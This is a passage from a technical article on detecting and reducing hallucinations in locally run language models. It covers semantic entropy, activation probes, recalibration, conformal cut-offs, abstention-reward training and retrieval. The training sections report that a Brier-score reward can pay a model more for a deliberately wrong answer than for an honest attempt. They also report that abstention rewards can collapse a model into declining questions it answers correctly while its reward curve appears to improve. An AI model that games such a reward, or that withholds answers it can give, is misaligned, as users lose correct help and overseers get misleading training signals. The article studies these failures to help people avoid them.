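2. Use a small entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, to compare every pair in both directions. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Born on 15 June" implies "born in June", but not the reverse, so these two stay apart.
3. Divide the size of each group by the number of samples to get its share, p.
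4. Calculate the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p × log p

Suppose the five answers are "15 June", "June 15th", "It was 15 June", "3 March" and "March 3rd". They form two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.67. H ranges from 0, when all five answers have the same meaning, to log 5, or 1.61, when all five give different dates. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which turns 0.67 into 0.42. A program that compared only the wording would count five different answers and report the maximum.

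*Semantic Energy* (2025) describes other versions that weight each answer by its probability. If the three June answers made up 80% of the samples' combined probability, the entropy would fall to 0.50.

Drawing five samples requires four extra answers and up to 20 entailment checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats this extra computation as the method's main obstacle and proposes a statistical estimate that needs less of it. The entailment model can be small. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses RoBERTa-large, which has a few hundred million parameters. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 for the grouping, so a local user who did the same would send their text to a provider.

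### Second Guess

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal designed Second Guess, a stability test for multiple-choice questions that needs less compute. It prompts the model twice, once with the question's normal options and once with "I don't know" added at a random position. If the model picks the same option both times, the program keeps the answer; otherwise, it records an abstention.

The study tested Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The next table converts the study's averages into results per 100 questions. Self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct and withholds the answer if the model rejects it. The entropy cut-off withholds an answer when the model's probabilities were unusually spread out.

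| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | +20 | −61 |
| Self-evaluation | 54 | 33 | 13 | +21 | −44 |
| Entropy cut-off | 55 | 32 | 13 | +23 | −41 |
| Second Guess | 50 | 20 | 29 | +30 | −10 |

Second Guess halved the number of wrong answers but also withheld about 9 right ones per 100 questions. Composite risk, the paper's main measure, counts both wrong answers and withheld right answers, and it fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. The paper reports 32.6% for self-evaluation, but that figure omits the right answers that self-evaluation withheld. Including them raises it to roughly 38%.

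Part of Second Guess's advantage comes from withholding more answers. About 68% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 64% for the entropy cut-off, so the two were similarly good at choosing what to withhold. A stricter entropy cut-off might have closed much of the gap. But Second Guess needs no cut-off or labelled questions, which is a practical advantage.

Adding an "I don't know" option works mainly by making the model switch to another of the original options. Only 32 of the 471 changed answers became "I don't know". The method helped most on hard questions. For Llama on SuperGPQA, composite risk fell from 68% to 42%. It did not fall for Qwen on CommonsenseQA, where 86% of answers were already right. The models answered without reasoning first, and nobody has shown that the method works on open-ended questions.

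### Classifiers that read activations

A model's activations can contain information about likely errors that its answer does not express. To extract it, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that usually just computes a weighted sum of the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and record its activations and whether each answer was right.
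2. Train a separate probe for every layer and several token positions.
3. Choose the best one on a fifth of the training questions, set aside for this purpose.
4. Test that probe once on new questions.

A probe can read the activations before the model writes anything, so the program doesn't spend time generating an answer it would withhold. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe predicted Qwen2.5-3B's errors on mathematics problems with an AUROC of about 0.94, though on only 100 examples. In one case, the model answered 7,800 instead of 1,820 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93% chance of an error. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a probe in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*.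 When errors on science questions were limited to 10%, their probe let Qwen3-4B answer only 5% of the questions, whereas using the model's probability for its chosen option let it answer 85%.

Xu and colleagues use activations in a more elaborate method. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Their method measures how much the MLP contributes to the result, how far it turns the activation vector, and whether the vector points in the direction typical of correct answers. The turn matters because only a change in the vector's direction, not its length, can change the most likely token. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

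Their AUROC results for Gemma-3-4B include SAR, a variant of token probability that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning:

| Signal | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | Simple Questions | SciQ | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
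| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Geometry method | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The geometry method also had the highest average scores on the two Llama models, at 0.80 and 0.77, compared with 0.72 and 0.66 for perplexity. Semantic entropy averaged slightly lower than perplexity on all three models, even though it requires much more computation.

These conditions favour the geometry method. It was trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on examples from the same dataset, so the table does not show how well it would work on a new subject. Training classifiers on the other signals mostly did not improve them, which suggests that the activations do add information. On CommonsenseQA, though, the geometry method beat perplexity by only 0.01.

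### Recalibrating with 200 questions

An average token probability of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance of being right. Recalibration finds out what it does mean by comparing the signal with graded answers. Suppose a user grades a model's answers to 200 questions, of which 100 are right, and sorts them from the strongest signal to the weakest:

| Position in the list | Right in this group | Recalibrated probability | Accuracy if the model answers everything down to here |
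|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 37 of 40 | 93% | 93% |
| 41–80 | 28 of 40 | 70% | 81% |
| 81–120 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 69% |
| 121–160 | 11 of 40 | 28% | 59% |
| 161–200 | 6 of 40 | 15% | 50% |

If a new answer's signal falls within the second group's range, the answer gets a probability of 70%. Isotonic regression, the method Moon uses, also converts signals to probabilities, but it fits a stepped curve that never falls as the signal rises instead of using fixed groups.

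To get an average accuracy of 80%, the user would place the cut-off after the 80th answer. Coverage is then 40%, and 65 of the 80 answers are right, or 81%. The 95% intervals are 33% to 47% for coverage and 71% to 88% for accuracy. The true accuracy is probably a little below 81%, because the user picked the cut-off and measured accuracy on the same questions. Picking the cut-off on half the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half avoids this bias but widens the intervals.

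Average accuracy may be the wrong target, because the more accurate first group raises the average while answers 41 to 80 are right only 70% of the time. If mistakes are serious enough that every answer needs an 80% chance of being right, only the first group is accurate enough to keep.

Recalibration keeps the answers in essentially the same order, so it can't fix a signal with an AUROC near 0.5. It can greatly improve a useful signal that is on the wrong scale. In Moon's test of OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold, raw P(True) lost 89 points per 100 questions, but it gained 2 after recalibration on 200 labelled questions.

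### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods choose a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. In the version Salem and colleagues use, the program calculates the highest plausible error rate for each possible cut-off, at 95% confidence. It then picks the loosest cut-off that keeps this rate within the user's limit.

With a 20% limit on the error rate, the cut-off after 80 answers fails because, with 15 errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 27%. The cut-off after 40 answers passes because, with 3 errors, the plausible maximum is 18%. Among the five cut-offs in the example, requiring the guarantee halves coverage from 40% to 20%.

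Stricter limits on the error rate require more labelled questions. To certify an error rate below 10%, the program needs at least 29 answers with no errors. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, 25 labelled questions were too few to certify anything, 50 allowed the model to answer 28% of questions, 100 allowed 56%, and 500 allowed 70%.

Xu and colleagues let the user choose the coverage first and then calculate a lower bound for accuracy:

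accuracy on answered questions ≥ r ÷ (a + 1 ÷ (n + 1)) × c ÷ n

Here a is the chosen coverage, n is the number of labelled questions, c is the number the model got right, and r is a slightly cautious estimate of the share of right answers that pass the cut-off. In the example, 65 of the 100 right answers pass, so r is 65 ÷ 101. At 40% coverage, the bound is 79%. This method is less cautious than the other because it assumes the model's true accuracy is exactly the 50% measured on the labelled questions.

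Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new questions in with the labelled ones would make no detectable difference. Their guarantee also applies to a whole set of answers, so it gives little information about any single answer or any one subject within the set.

Even when the assumption held, Salem and colleagues found that their models exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of random trials, instead of the intended 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. A guarantee can also be useless if the model is too weak. On open trivia questions, their models could not certify any answers, even with 500 labelled questions.

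### Where these signals fail

A model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer across samples. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in all five, the semantic entropy is zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and that four types of detector all struggle with them. This is consistent with semantic entropy's low scores on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. Second Guess has the same weakness. On SuperGPQA, 101 of the 190 answers that the four models kept were wrong. Classifiers that also use a second model's activations can catch more of these errors, and a home user can try a simpler version by asking a model from another family the same question.

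Averaging token probabilities over a long answer can hide an error. Suppose a 100-token answer has 98 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and a two-token name with a probability of 0.2 for each token. The geometric mean is 0.92, close to the 0.95 it would be if the model were certain of the name. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* avoids this by scoring each name or other short span by its most uncertain token. Semantic entropy must also be computed separately for each claim, because two long answers rarely imply each other in full. Ten claims with five samples each would require 50 continuations.

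A change of subject can make both cut-offs and probes unreliable. The mathematics probe for Qwen2.5-3B fell to an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on science questions, while probes trained on those questions reached 0.63 to 0.69. Other probes transfer better, such as one in *No Answer Needed* (2025) that was trained on trivia and generalized to every other dataset tested except the mathematics set GSM8K. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model could answer a question. On new tasks, it kept some ability to distinguish questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

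A cut-off can fail when questions get harder, even within one subject. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials. Using a separate cut-off for each difficulty level prevented this. A cut-off can also fail when the prompt changes. When they switched to a prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate with the old cut-off was 20%. Recalibrating lowered it to 7% but also cut coverage from 67% to 36%.

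A cut-off is also valid only for the quantized file it was set on. Salem and colleagues recalibrated at each precision, and average error stayed below 10% at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Between 16 and 4 bits, however, coverage fell from 85% to 76% for Qwen3-4B and from 29% to 6% for Gemma-3-4B. Salem and colleagues advise against reusing an old cut-off on a newly quantized model, though they did not test this. Cacioli's results support the advice. When Cacioli measured how informative confidence was, given the difficulty of the questions, arts ranked last of four subjects at 5 bits and first at 16. Cacioli also used the 5-bit results to choose the weakest subject and tried to improve it, but found no benefit at 16 bits.

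Quantization methods that rely on sample text may be able to limit such shifts. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) adds examples to this text on which the original model was uncertain. Across eight models, the mix of examples that best preserved the boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions was not the best for multiple-choice questions.

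### What suits a 16 or 24 GB card

The next table shows the estimated extra time for a 100-token answer from a dense 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, based on the reading and writing speeds Bartlett measured.

| Signal | Extra work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | None |
| P(True) in both letter orders | Two readings of about 200 tokens | 0.3 seconds |
| Probe on activations | One small calculation | Almost none |
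| Agreement among five samples | Four more answers | 9 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | Four more answers and up to 20 entailment checks | 9 seconds plus the checks |

On a 16 GB card, recalibrated token probability is the best starting point. It takes no extra memory, works with ordinary quantized files and did about as well as semantic entropy in Xu and colleagues' tests. P(True) needs little enough compute to try on the same 200 questions, and the user can keep whichever signal has the higher AUROC. If no labelled questions are available, Second Guess is a good alternative for multiple-choice questions.

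A 24 GB card has enough memory to sample several answers at once. With a dense model, the card can read the weights once for all the answers, so generating five takes much less than five times as long as generating one. For Llama-3.1-8B, five answers of 200 tokens add only about 130 megabytes to the context cache. Sampling is worth the extra time and memory for short answers that matter, but in reasoning mode, four more attempts of 5,000 tokens each would take nearly eight minutes if the program ran them one after another.

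Probes and the geometry method suit users who can program and have thousands of graded answers. Both usually need research software instead of llama.cpp. The geometry method's memory use also grows with the square of the text length. For a 32-layer model reading a 30,000-token document, storing all the attention measurements at 16 bits would alone take about 29 gigabytes, more than either card has.

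## Training a small model to say it does not know

A threshold applied outside the model hides doubtful answers but does not change the model. Anyone with the weights can instead train the model to abstain. Training makes small models abstain more often, sometimes far too often, but it less reliably teaches them which questions to decline.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers change a model's confidence before anyone downloads it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Llama-3.1-8B through the post-training stages of Tulu 3. It tested each version on the same 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

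| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised examples | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Supervised training gives the model one target reply per prompt, so the model scores worse if it spreads its probability over several replies. Preference training makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and the standard method sets no limit on that difference. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, which concentrates the probabilities further.

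Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 852 in the finished model, but confident right answers nearly quadrupled too. At this level of confidence, the base model was well calibrated and the finished model was overconfident. Huang and colleagues give three different counts for the same base model in different tables (23, 38 and 63), so the direction of the change is better supported than its exact size. Sampling again often fails to expose these errors, since 68% of them came back unchanged in the instruction-tuned models they tested.

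For models that reason before answering, it also matters when the program reads their confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. The supervised version learned to imitate correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The reinforcement learning version received a reward for each correct final answer. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

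The table shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted success, and whether confidence after reasoning helped to pick an answer from many attempts.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
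| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement learning version's AUROC of 0.32 before reasoning is worse than chance, meaning that it tended to be more confident about problems it then failed. Its confidence became a useful predictor of success once it had committed to an approach. The distilled version's confidence became less reliable as it reasoned, and late in the process it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Supervised training gave the best signal for deciding which attempts to stop midway. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, stopping doubtful attempts raised the average accuracy of the remaining ones from 19% to 27% while using 30% of the tokens.

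A user whose model learned to reason through reinforcement learning should therefore measure its confidence after it reasons. But Li and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on mathematics, so the result may not hold when a model recalls facts.

### R-Tuning and supervised training

Fine-tuning on correct answers can encourage guessing. The training data usually includes facts the model never learned, and *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) explains that the model has to answer questions about them anyway. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 6% of the questions when the prompt allowed it to, and on none after ordinary fine-tuning.

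R-Tuning, published in 2024, changes the labels:

1. Ask the model every training question, usually several times.
2. Where it is reliably right, keep the correct answer as the label.
3. Where it is not, replace the label with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

In the tests by Gao and colleagues, this cut Llama's wrong answers on Natural Questions from 55% to 18%, and its right answers from 39% to 25%. The training transferred badly to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model had answered 82% correctly before training, but afterwards it abstained on 88% and got 10% right, because it had learned to abstain often without learning which questions it could answer.

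The labels are also crude, because a half-known fact must be labeled either known or unknown. They also describe the model as it was before training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that after this kind of training, a model can abstain too much or still hallucinate. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* instead weights each example by how well the model knows the fact. It reports that the resulting model is about as accurate as one with ordinary fine-tuning and expresses uncertainty better on both familiar and new subjects.

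### A reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning needs correct answers to check against, but nobody has to label in advance which questions to decline. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. A reward that allows for abstention has three parts:

right answer: +1, abstention: r, wrong answer: −λ

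This is the scoring rule for tests again, with λ as the penalty and a reward r for abstaining. Answering pays when the probability p of being right is high enough:

p > (r + λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty λ of 1, answering a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while answering one with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | 30% question | 80% question |
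|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | Answer | Answer |
| 0 | 50% | Abstain | Answer |
| 0.7 | 85% | Abstain | Abstain |

If a model earns no more for saying it does not know than for giving a wrong answer, training cannot favour abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) found that such a reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it.

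*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with a penalty of 1. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, "I don't know" offered | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
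| −0.25 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite went from answering everything to answering nothing within a narrow range of rewards. Qwen3-4B changed more gradually. At a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so training gained nothing for a user who weighs the two equally. If a wrong answer subtracts 3 points, training raises the score from −17 to +17. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and it did not cover a new subject.

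On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before reinforcement learning, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the labels were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version abstained on 39% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but its right answers also fell from 46% to 35%. Fine-tuning first on R-Tuning labels instead gave worse results, with 21% right and 34% wrong, probably because too many of those labels were "I don't know".

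### How training can end in silence

The break-even formula treats each question separately, but the model uses the same weights to answer all of them. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only mistakes and abstentions. Abstaining is the best reply in those groups, so the model becomes more likely to abstain in general. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With the smallest batches they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. It then stopped learning because all its replies earned the same reward.

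*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward signal from hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points overall. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. Yet when forced to answer, the model still got at least 94% of them right. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000.

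The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, did not help because its effect weakens as the probability of answering approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

Some common training recipes divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. When a group contains one answer among many abstentions, this cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that a penalty of 4.5, which should make answering worthwhile only above 82% confidence, then works like a penalty of 1, with a threshold of 50%.

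They built their question mixture to provoke the collapse. A user can lower the risk by choosing questions that the model gets right often enough that answering all of them would earn a positive score. Even when answering everything would earn a negative score, the model may not stop answering completely. In the medical tests of *Honesty over Accuracy*, answering everything would have lost points at penalties of 2 and 5, but the trained models still answered 21% and 7% of the questions, respectively.

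### What abstention costs in right answers

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on whether the model can answer the question. Abstaining earns −1 if any reply in a group of attempts is correct and +1 if none is. To keep the model from abstaining too often, the first stage of training rewards only correct answers on half of the questions. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a graded reward, in which abstaining earns 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

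The next table gives the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly and incorrectly. The model abstained on the rest. All the training used Natural Questions, so the other two columns show how well the behaviour carried over to other datasets.

| Method | Natural Questions | BioASQ (biomedicine) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
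| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 1.9 |
| Rewards of +1, 0, −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |

KARL's abstention carried over to both new datasets, with almost no loss of right answers compared with prompting. But reinforcement learning also made the model better at answering. Compared with the same kind of training aimed only at right answers, KARL gave about 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions on Natural Questions. If each mistake loses 3 points, the simpler +1, 0, −1 reward scores slightly better than KARL on that dataset, at about 0 points per 100 questions against −7. However, the simpler reward cut right answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 64% to 53%, while KARL kept 63%.

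*Honesty over Accuracy* calls its version of the three-part reward Reinforced Hesitation. Abstaining earns 0, and the researchers trained a separate model for each penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on short medical exam questions and tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% | 52.5% |
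| 1 | 42.8% | 32.8% | 24.4% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 7.1% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

The behaviour carried over to the new question format, though both datasets are medical. Under its own penalty, each penalized model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, but by only 10, 5 and 1 points per 100 questions. At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on nearly everything, which was reasonable because answering would have required 91% confidence and no version was that accurate.

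The training worked better for mathematics. Without a penalty, Qwen3.5-4B solved 88.5% of hard competition problems and got 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 87.6% and got 6.3% wrong. The problems it declined were also harder: the version without a penalty solved only 34% of them. The medical model with the same penalty was less good at choosing which questions to decline: on MedQA, the version without a penalty got 36% of the declined questions right, compared with 52.5% of all questions. A model can notice an error in a calculation more easily than it can check a half-remembered fact.

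*DeclineCraft* (2026) took three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain and tested them on questions that came with retrieved documents. All three abstained correctly more often and attempted fewer of the questions they could have answered, so the fine-tuning made them more cautious but no better at judging when to answer. Abstain-R1 3B scored 44.9% overall, below the 49.1% of the model it started from, though it had been trained without documents and the task was unfamiliar to it.

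### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can make the model answer every question during training, reward it for an accurate confidence estimate, and apply a threshold only in use. Che and colleagues recommend this reward:

α × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and c is the reported confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. Used alone, it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right. An honest attempt with 40% confidence earns 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns a perfect 1. With α set to 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

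Training Qwen2.5-1.5B this way raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, with no collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a probe to read confidence from the model's activations, so the results don't show that the model can state its confidence in words. The researchers also did not test new subjects.

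*Honesty over Accuracy* reported less favourable results for a similar reward. On mathematics, a model trained to state its confidence did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when mistakes carried no penalty, and worse whenever they did. The difference may arise because the model had to state its confidence, which small models do badly. It may also arise because the model solved most of these problems, which lowered the risk of the collapse that the confidence reward is meant to prevent.

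*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* separates answering a question from judging whether the answer is right. The researchers left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a selector, an adapter on the same model, to do the judging. They compared it with P(True), recalibrated on 500 questions, and with reinforcement learning on the answering model. The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

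| Method | TriviaQA: right / wrong | NQ-Open (new dataset): right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 45 / 34 | 15 / 42 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 22 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 16 / 5 | 4 / 7 |
| Trained selector | 26 / 4 | 5 / 4 |

The selector clearly beat recalibrated P(True) on the dataset it was trained on. On NQ-Open it still beat P(True) on average, but scored lower than always abstaining would. The changes to the reinforcement learning recipe had no consistent effect. One of them raised the score in two of three runs and lowered it in the third, so a home user who tries reinforcement learning once could easily mistake a lucky run for a real improvement. The results of Moon's fine-tuning experiment also depended heavily on the thresholds and wording used in training.

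### Training on a consumer card

Consumer GPUs don't have enough memory to update every weight. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072 trainable numbers to the 16.8 million frozen ones, or 0.8%. The frozen weights can stay compressed to 4 bits each. The estimates below leave out the activations, which need a few more gigabytes even with short questions.

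| Model | Training all weights | Adapter, 16-bit model | Adapter, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 128 GB | 17 GB | 6 GB |
| 14.8 billion | 237 GB | 31 GB | 10 GB |
| 27 billion | 432 GB | 56 GB | 18 GB |

Supervised training should therefore fit on a 16 GB card for an 8-billion-parameter model, a 24 GB card for a 14-billion-parameter model, and a 32 GB card for a 27-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning needs more memory because the card also has to generate several replies at a time. These memory figures are estimates. Jha and colleagues and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* both trained adapters for 16-bit models, using hardware with more memory than a consumer card, so neither shows how well abstention training works on a 4-bit model.

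A selector is the best first project. It used 2,000 training questions with four sampled answers each, plus the 500 calibration questions. On a small Nvidia GB10 machine with 128 GB of shared memory, preparing the answers and other shared data took under two hours, and each training run took about 40 minutes. The adapter can be switched off for answering and on for judging, so the GPU has to hold only one copy of the model. Reinforcement learning runs on the same machine used 504 questions and took about two hours each. Other projects used far more data. Jha and colleagues used about 8,000 questions and 24 hours per run, and KARL used 19,200 questions.

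Before training, the user should run the model on test questions kept out of the training data and record which ones it gets right. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses this split between right and wrong answers to judge the trained model. Suppose the original model got 100 of 200 questions right. If the trained model declines 70 of the 100 questions the original got wrong and 10 of the 100 it got right, it has learned something useful about when to decline. If it declines 70 from each group, it is abstaining at random.

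The home test suggested earlier also needs questions from a second subject and a few reasoning problems. During reinforcement learning, the user should watch the share of questions answered, since the average reward can hide a collapse. The trained model then has to beat the untrained one with a recalibrated threshold, because recalibrating takes far less effort than training. If the user compresses the finished model again, they need to repeat the tests on the new file.

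Automatic grading needs checking before training starts, because a strict grader marks some correct answers wrong. In a hand-checked sample from the Qwen3-14B experiments, exact matching had marked 62 replies wrong, but 40 of them were correct. The sample was not representative, but a model trained on such labels may become cautious about questions it can answer correctly.

### How later fine-tuning undoes abstention

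Training a model for another purpose can remove its ability to abstain. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B new facts from three datasets, two fictional and one drawn from news in early 2025. They then asked unrelated questions that neither model could answer. Both had abstained appropriately before the training. The table shows how often people judged that the models still admitted ignorance.

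| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0% | 0% |
| Low-rank adapter | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| New facts mixed with unanswerable questions | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Llama's training ended before then, and the original model replied that it had no information. After adapter training on unrelated facts, the model answered "Ringo Starr's".

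SEAT freezes most of the weights. It also makes a copy of each training example, replaces the real name with an invented one, and penalizes the model for responding to the copy differently from how the original model would. This teaches the new fact without teaching the model to answer every similar question. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly with all five methods, so testing only those facts would not have revealed the damage.

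A home user without SEAT's code can mix unanswerable questions, labelled "I don't know", into the training data. This method preserved about half to four fifths of the abstentions. Shen and colleagues only tested teaching models facts, so training for code or writing style may do less harm. But many downloadable models are versions of well-known ones that third parties have fine-tuned, and the original's abstention score may not apply to them.

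## Giving the model documents and search

Giving a model documents can replace a wrong answer with a right one, whereas prompts and thresholds can only hold back the wrong one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds passages relevant to the question, puts them in the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. The model then needs to store fewer facts, but it still has to detect when the passages lack the answer.

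### How it works on a home computer

*DeclineCraft* tests models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using pages from the game's wiki. *DeclineCraft* describes the usual steps:

1. Split the documents into passages, here of up to 1,500 characters with an overlap of 250.
2. Run each passage through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
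3. Search for the question twice, once by keywords and once by comparing lists. Keywords find exact names, and embeddings find the same idea in other words.
4. Merge the two rankings by giving each passage 1 ÷ (60 + rank) points for every list it appears in. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other gets 0.032 points, about twice as many as one that comes first in a single list.
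5. Put the five best passages in the prompt with the question.

Five passages of this size contain about 1,900 tokens and add 0.25 gigabytes to Llama-3.1-8B's context cache, while a 30,000-token document adds 3.9 gigabytes. The embedding model also needs memory. The one in *DeclineCraft* has 8 billion parameters and takes up more than 8 gigabytes at 8 bits. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used the much smaller BGE-small, along with 4-bit language models, so that the tests would run on one consumer card.

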